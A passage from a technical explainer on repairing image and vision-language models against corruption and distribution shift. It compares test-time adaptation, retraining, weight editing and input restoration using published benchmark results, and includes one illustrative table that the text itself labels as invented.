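A repaired model in deployment is more likely to encounter images from a new camera or an unusual storm than an attacker who has studied the repair. Developers measured most of the gains described so far in their own tests, and several of those tests used the same corruptions as the training. Whether a repair is worth installing also depends on what else an operator could do with the same data.

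### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a repair method includes kinds of corruption it wasn't trained on. Leaving out one corruption at a time isn't enough. When Sabour and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of training, for example, they kept two similar kinds of noise. Leaving out all the noise corruptions would be a much harder test. Developers also need separate corruptions for choosing settings, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra ones for this purpose.

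The test should also cover:

- mild as well as severe corruption
- corruptions that occur together or change over time
- real shifts, such as a new camera, as well as synthetic ones
- clean images, to measure what the repair costs when nothing is wrong
- alternatives that get the same data and computing time as the repair

The figures in this table are invented, to show how an average can mislead.

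| Images | In the repair's training? | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 50% | 70% |
| Defocus blur | Yes | 55% | 67% |
| Fog | Yes | 60% | 70% |
| Elastic distortion | No | 60% | 54% |
| New camera | No | 70% | 66% |
| Clean | Yes | 90% | 88% |

Average accuracy rises by 14 points on the three known corruptions and falls by 5 on the two new shifts. The average over all five rises by 6.4 points, so it doesn't show the loss on the new shifts. If each corruption is equally common within its group, the repair raises average accuracy on corrupted images only when known corruptions make up more than 26% of them. If 90% of images are clean and the rest have known corruptions, the repair adds 1.4 points to overall accuracy through gains on the corrupted images but subtracts 1.8 through losses on the clean ones.

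### Fifteen methods under the same conditions

Developers often copy rival methods' scores from earlier papers, which may have used different weights or prompts. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reran 15 test-time adaptation methods for CLIP with the same weights, caption template and image order. Eight of the methods adapt to one image at a time, using 64 altered copies of it, and the other seven learn from the stream of test images. All were tested on 15 datasets, made up of ImageNet, four variants of it (including sketches and artistic renditions) and ten specialised collections, such as aircraft and satellite images.

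The earliest method, TPT, adjusts the caption's vectors until CLIP's predictions on the altered copies become more confident. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Calibration error is the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, specialised | Accuracy, ImageNet sets | Calibration error, specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
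| CLIP alone | 55.8% | 44.2% | 5.7 |
| TPT | 57.8% | 47.2% | 11.3 |
| C-TPT | 57.4% | 46.2% | 6.6 |
| BoostAdapter | 58.6% | 48.1% | 17.3 |
| ECALP | 59.4% | 46.1% | 32.2 |

TPT gained 2 points on the specialised datasets, and the best later method added only 1.6 more. On the ImageNet sets, the best later method added 0.9 points. ECALP was the most accurate method on the specialised datasets but also the worst calibrated, so an operator could no longer rely on its confidence to decide which answers to check.

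The gains also depended on the model. On SigLIP, a similar network trained with a different loss, TPT gained 0.2 points on the specialised datasets, and the other six single-image methods Sheng and colleagues tried lowered accuracy.

Attacked images in a stream can also harm methods that learn from it. When Sheng and colleagues mixed attacked images into the stream, five of eight online versions lost between 1.4 and 1.9 points on the ordinary images. One of them fell from 35.8% to 14.8% on satellite images, below the 23.1% that CLIP scored without adaptation. The researchers suspect that some methods store attacked images in memory and so form inaccurate class centres. A repair that keeps a running average of activations, as NEO and PEA do, could have the same problem.

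The benchmark doesn't measure activation repair directly. Most of its methods change the caption or the classifier, it tests natural shifts rather than the common corruptions, and it leaves out methods that need ImageNet statistics, such as PEA. Still, its results are a good reason to distrust gains of a point or two that only a method's developers have measured.

### Streams that keep changing

A method that adapts as it runs can get worse over time. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested this with streams of 7.5 million images, ten times as long as the usual test. Each image has two corruptions, and one slowly fades out as the other grows. To keep the difficulty constant, they measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on many combinations of corruptions and chose sequences that kept it at about 34%, 17% or 2%. They ran each difficulty at three speeds of change and with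 three orders of corruptions.

The table compares the usual test, which joins the 15 common corruptions at severity 5, with the long stream of medium difficulty.

| Method | What it changes | Usual test | Long stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Batch-normalisation re-estimation | Means and spreads | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| Tent | Weights, to raise confidence | 15.6% | 1.4% |
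| ETA | The same, but skips uncertain or repetitive predictions | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| EATA | As ETA, with a penalty for leaving the original weights | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| RDumb | As ETA, with a full reset every 1,000 batches | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA seemed to be among the best methods on the usual test but ended at almost zero on the long one. Tent, ETA and EATA all learn from the network's own predictions, so a wrong but confident prediction can push the weights toward more errors of the same kind. EATA's penalty prevented the collapse on a ResNet-50 but not on a vision transformer, where EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation.

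RDumb's resets work because ETA adapts quickly. On the four extra corruptions, ETA reached its best accuracy after about 12,500 images, and RDumb resets the model only every 64,000. Press and colleagues chose that interval using the same corruptions, so the test streams didn't influence it. On the hardest streams, however, RDumb lowered a Swin transformer's accuracy from 9.3% to 8.0%.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports the same long-stream problem on artistic renditions and on DomainNet, which mixes photographs with drawings and other styles. The problem also affects newer methods, including those in which a slowly changing copy of the network supervises the adaptation. According to the paper, RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after each reset, and no single reset interval is likely to suit every case. The paper's own method reportedly does about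 as well without an interval to tune.

In Press and colleagues' ResNet-50 tests, the network with re-estimated batch-normalisation statistics never did worse than the unadapted one. The statistics come from the current batch alone, so mistakes can't build up. This is an advantage of simple activation repairs, but those that average over a long history lose part of it. For example, after a million foggy images, a thousand rainy ones would move NEO's average only 0.1% of the way to the new mean.

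### How much damage is left to repair?

Newer models might be robust enough not to need repair. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 133 kinds of altered image: 42 corruptions at three severities each, and seven simple changes such as flipping the picture.

On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image, the nine models in the main comparison each lost 2 to 4 points on average across all 133 settings, but 26 to 34 points in their worst setting. The largest losses came from upsampling, which enlarges the image and leaves resampling artefacts, and from elastic distortion.

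How bad an image looks is a poor predictor of the loss. The mildest glass blur caused an average loss of 8.1 points, while the strongest reduction in brightness caused a loss of 1.6. Glass blur even did less harm at higher severities, so testing a repair only at severity 5 may miss the hardest case.

Most of these settings leave little accuracy to recover, so a repair that slightly reduces accuracy on clean input could easily lose more than it recovers. The large losses come from spatial distortions, and in the multimodal encoders described earlier, a fixed correction could remove almost none of the shift caused by elastic distortion. Saxena and colleagues did not test any repairs, so we don't yet know whether a correction that uses the whole image could do better.

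### Retraining on corrupted images

An operator who can't use an activation repair, or doesn't want one, has three main alternatives.

| Approach | Data it needs | Extra work per input | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching statistics | Test inputs, usually with stored clean statistics | Usually little | Switch it off |
| Trained repair module | Usually clean and corrupted pairs, or labels | Usually little | Switch it off |
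| Retraining | Labelled images and a way to corrupt them | None | Reload the old weights |
| Weight editing | A few corrupted inputs with cleansed versions | None | Subtract the edit |
| Input restoration | Usually clean and corrupted pairs | Running another network | Switch it off |

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, retrain a convolutional network to rely on the same parts of an image before and after corruption. They measure this with class activation maps. At each location, the map for class $c$ is

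$$M_c = \sum_k w_k^c f_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the activation of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer and $w_k^c$ is the weight from that channel to the class. The map is high where the network finds evidence for the class.

AR2 alternates between two kinds of training. The first teaches the network to make its maps for both the clean and corrupted versions of an image match the original network's map for the clean version. The second is ordinary training on labelled clean and corrupted images. AR2's aim is similar to that of a repair module trained on clean activations, but AR2 changes the network's own weights.

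On ImageNet-C, AR2 lowered the mean corruption error, which is measured relative to a reference network's error, from 76.4 to 54.0. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered images, reached 64.1. The comparison favors AR2 because it trains a separate network for each corruption and tests it on that corruption, while AugMix uses a single network that isn't trained on the test corruptions. To get AR2's results in practice, an operator would need to store 15 networks and know which corruption each image has.

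Each AR2 network was trained for one synthetic corruption, so its results on the other 14 are more useful for judging how it handles unfamiliar damage. On CIFAR-10, error rose in only 7 of 210 cases and fell by more than 20 points in many others. On ImageNet-C, it rose in 72 of 210 cases, by 0.84 points on average. Training for one corruption therefore seldom did serious harm under another. Clean error on ImageNet rose from 23.9% to at most 24.5%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AR2's need for representative corrupted images may limit it on unseen corruptions.

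The evidence that AR2's maps are essential is less convincing. Without the map-matching step, the corruption error on CIFAR-10 was 82.0, compared with 30.4 for full AR2 and 94.2 for the original network. Under Gaussian noise, ordinary training lowered the error only from 186 to 166, which is surprisingly little for a network trained on that noise. Perhaps the comparison version trained too briefly or with unsuitable settings.

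The AR2 paper does not compare its method with an activation repair, but other experiments compare weight updates and repairs directly. With very little robot data, Suliga and colleagues' added corrections did far better on the weighted box than fine-tuning all the weights. In Press and colleagues' long stream, however, EATA's weight updates beat re-estimated statistics by 7.5 points on a ResNet-50. Small repairs seem to work better when data is scarce. Retraining is probably better with a full training set and a known corruption, though neither experiment tests that case.

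### Editing weights with a few examples

Retraining needs thousands of images, but a narrow fault may need only one. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, treat a layer with weights $W$ as a memory that turns an input vector, or key, into an output vector. They take the key $k^*$ from a corrupted image and change the weights so that it produces the output of the cleansed image:

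$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how the layer's keys usually vary, and the method solves for the vector $\Lambda$. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ limits how much the edit changes the layer's output for ordinary inputs. Suppose ordinary keys lie mostly along the first coordinate, with $C = \mathrm{diag}(100, 1)$, and a corrupted image gives the key $k^* = (1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k^* = (0.01, 1)$. Lowering the layer's output for this key from 3 to 1 requires $\Lambda \approx -1.98$, which changes the output for the ordinary key $(1, 0)$ by only about −0.02.

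The best layer to edit depends on the fault. The method estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference between the two predictions, edits the layer with the largest estimated contribution, and repeats. It stops when the difference is small enough or when accuracy on other images has fallen too far.

In one test, Yang and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, so that a small pattern in the image made the network choose a particular class. They directly compared weight editing with P-ClArC, a simple activation repair that adds a module to project the unwanted signal out of the activations.

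| Method | Cleansed images | Accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.7% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 91.6% | 13.2% |
| P-ClArC | 20 | 90.0% | 6.2% |
| Weight editing | 1 | 93.7% | 1.3% |
| Weight editing | 20 | 93.6% | 0.3% |

Weight editing did better on both measures. In another test, the network had learned to associate an irrelevant pattern with one class. P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean images of that class from 94% to 17%, probably because the projection also removed information the network needed. Weight editing with one cleansed image kept accuracy at 94%.

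These faults are much narrower than fog or a new camera. The network learned them from its training data, so the layer's usual keys already include the corrupted ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a new shift can produce keys outside the range that $C$ describes, and that the edit then disturbs other outputs. They also argue that editing under a new shift requires many samples, although they prove only that many samples are enough. Weight editing therefore looks better for a specific, repeatable fault, but the results don't support using it for weather or sensor noise.

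### Cleaning the input first

For vision-language models, input restoration has one clear advantage over activation repair, which is that an image restorer uses neighbouring pixels to fill in what a corrupted patch has lost. After their token-by-token corrections failed, Piórczyński and colleagues concluded that repairing image tokens is more like restoring an image than matching statistics.

In the direct comparisons, however, activation repair did better than cleaning the input, both with Li and colleagues' adapter and with Lamb and colleagues' hidden-layer denoisers. But both results come from the repairs' developers, who had more reason to tune their own method than the alternative.

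A restorer designed for the corruption in the test images can do much better. Restormer did so on questions about noisy images, but it made captions worse in another test. A fair comparison would train the restorer and the activation repair on the same pairs, then test both on families of corruption that were not in the training data.

Some damage is also much easier to undo in the image than inside the network. Saxena and colleagues' models scored 10.3 points lower on MMBench when the pictures were turned upside down, although this removes no information. Turning the picture back restores it exactly, while a repair inside the network would have to rearrange and correct every token.

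### Deciding when to repair

A repair that helps with heavy damage can hurt when there is little to fix. Piórczyński and colleagues' drift-weighted correction raised accuracy by 5.7 points under reduced contrast, averaged over three models. Changed brightness had lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.0 points, and there the correction lowered it by a further 1.3. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, correcting all the chosen layers at full strength lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points, while drift weighting raised it by 1.1, mostly by switching the correction off in many layers.

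An operator could make this decision for each input by measuring how far its activations are from clean ones. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, do this for medical images. They train an autoencoder on embeddings of familiar images from a frozen network. For a new embedding $z$ with reconstruction $\hat z$, the residual is $r = z-\hat z$, and the score is

$$S = r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r,$$

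where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the residuals on familiar images. The score gives more weight to directions in which the autoencoder is normally accurate. Suppose the residual has variance 4 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A residual of 2 in the first direction scores 1, while a residual of 0.5 in the second scores 25, although it is four times shorter.

The table gives the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one.

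| Unfamiliar images | Length of residual | MaRS |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue from different imaging devices | 86.5% | 93.4% |
| Children's chest X-rays, after training on adults' | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Different types of skin lesion | 50.9% | 59.2% |

The weighting helps in all three cases, but the skin lesions remain hard to detect. Di Salvo and colleagues turn the score into a decision by setting a threshold that 95% of familiar validation images fall below.

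Such a threshold could make the hypothetical repair from the start of this section useful. When 90% of images are clean and 10% have known corruptions, repairing every image lowers overall accuracy by 0.4 points. If the detector flags 80% of the corrupted images and 5% of the clean ones, repairing only the flagged images raises accuracy by about 1 point, assuming the repair has the same average effect on flagged and unflagged images.

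However, a detector can flag images that are unfamiliar but undamaged. MaRS detects children's X-rays about as reliably as a change of device, even though a child's X-ray can be sharp. A repair that moved its embedding toward those of adults could remove the information a doctor needs. In the invented example, the detector would probably flag images from the new camera too, and the repair would then lower accuracy on them by 4 points.

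A safer rule would depend on the kind of change as well as its size. The operator could store typical residuals for corruptions on which the repair has passed a test, and apply the repair only when a new residual resembles one of them. The system would leave other unfamiliar inputs unrepaired and warn a person. Di Salvo and colleagues tested only detection, so their results don't show how well this would work. The residual from a child's X-ray could still happen to resemble one from a known corruption.
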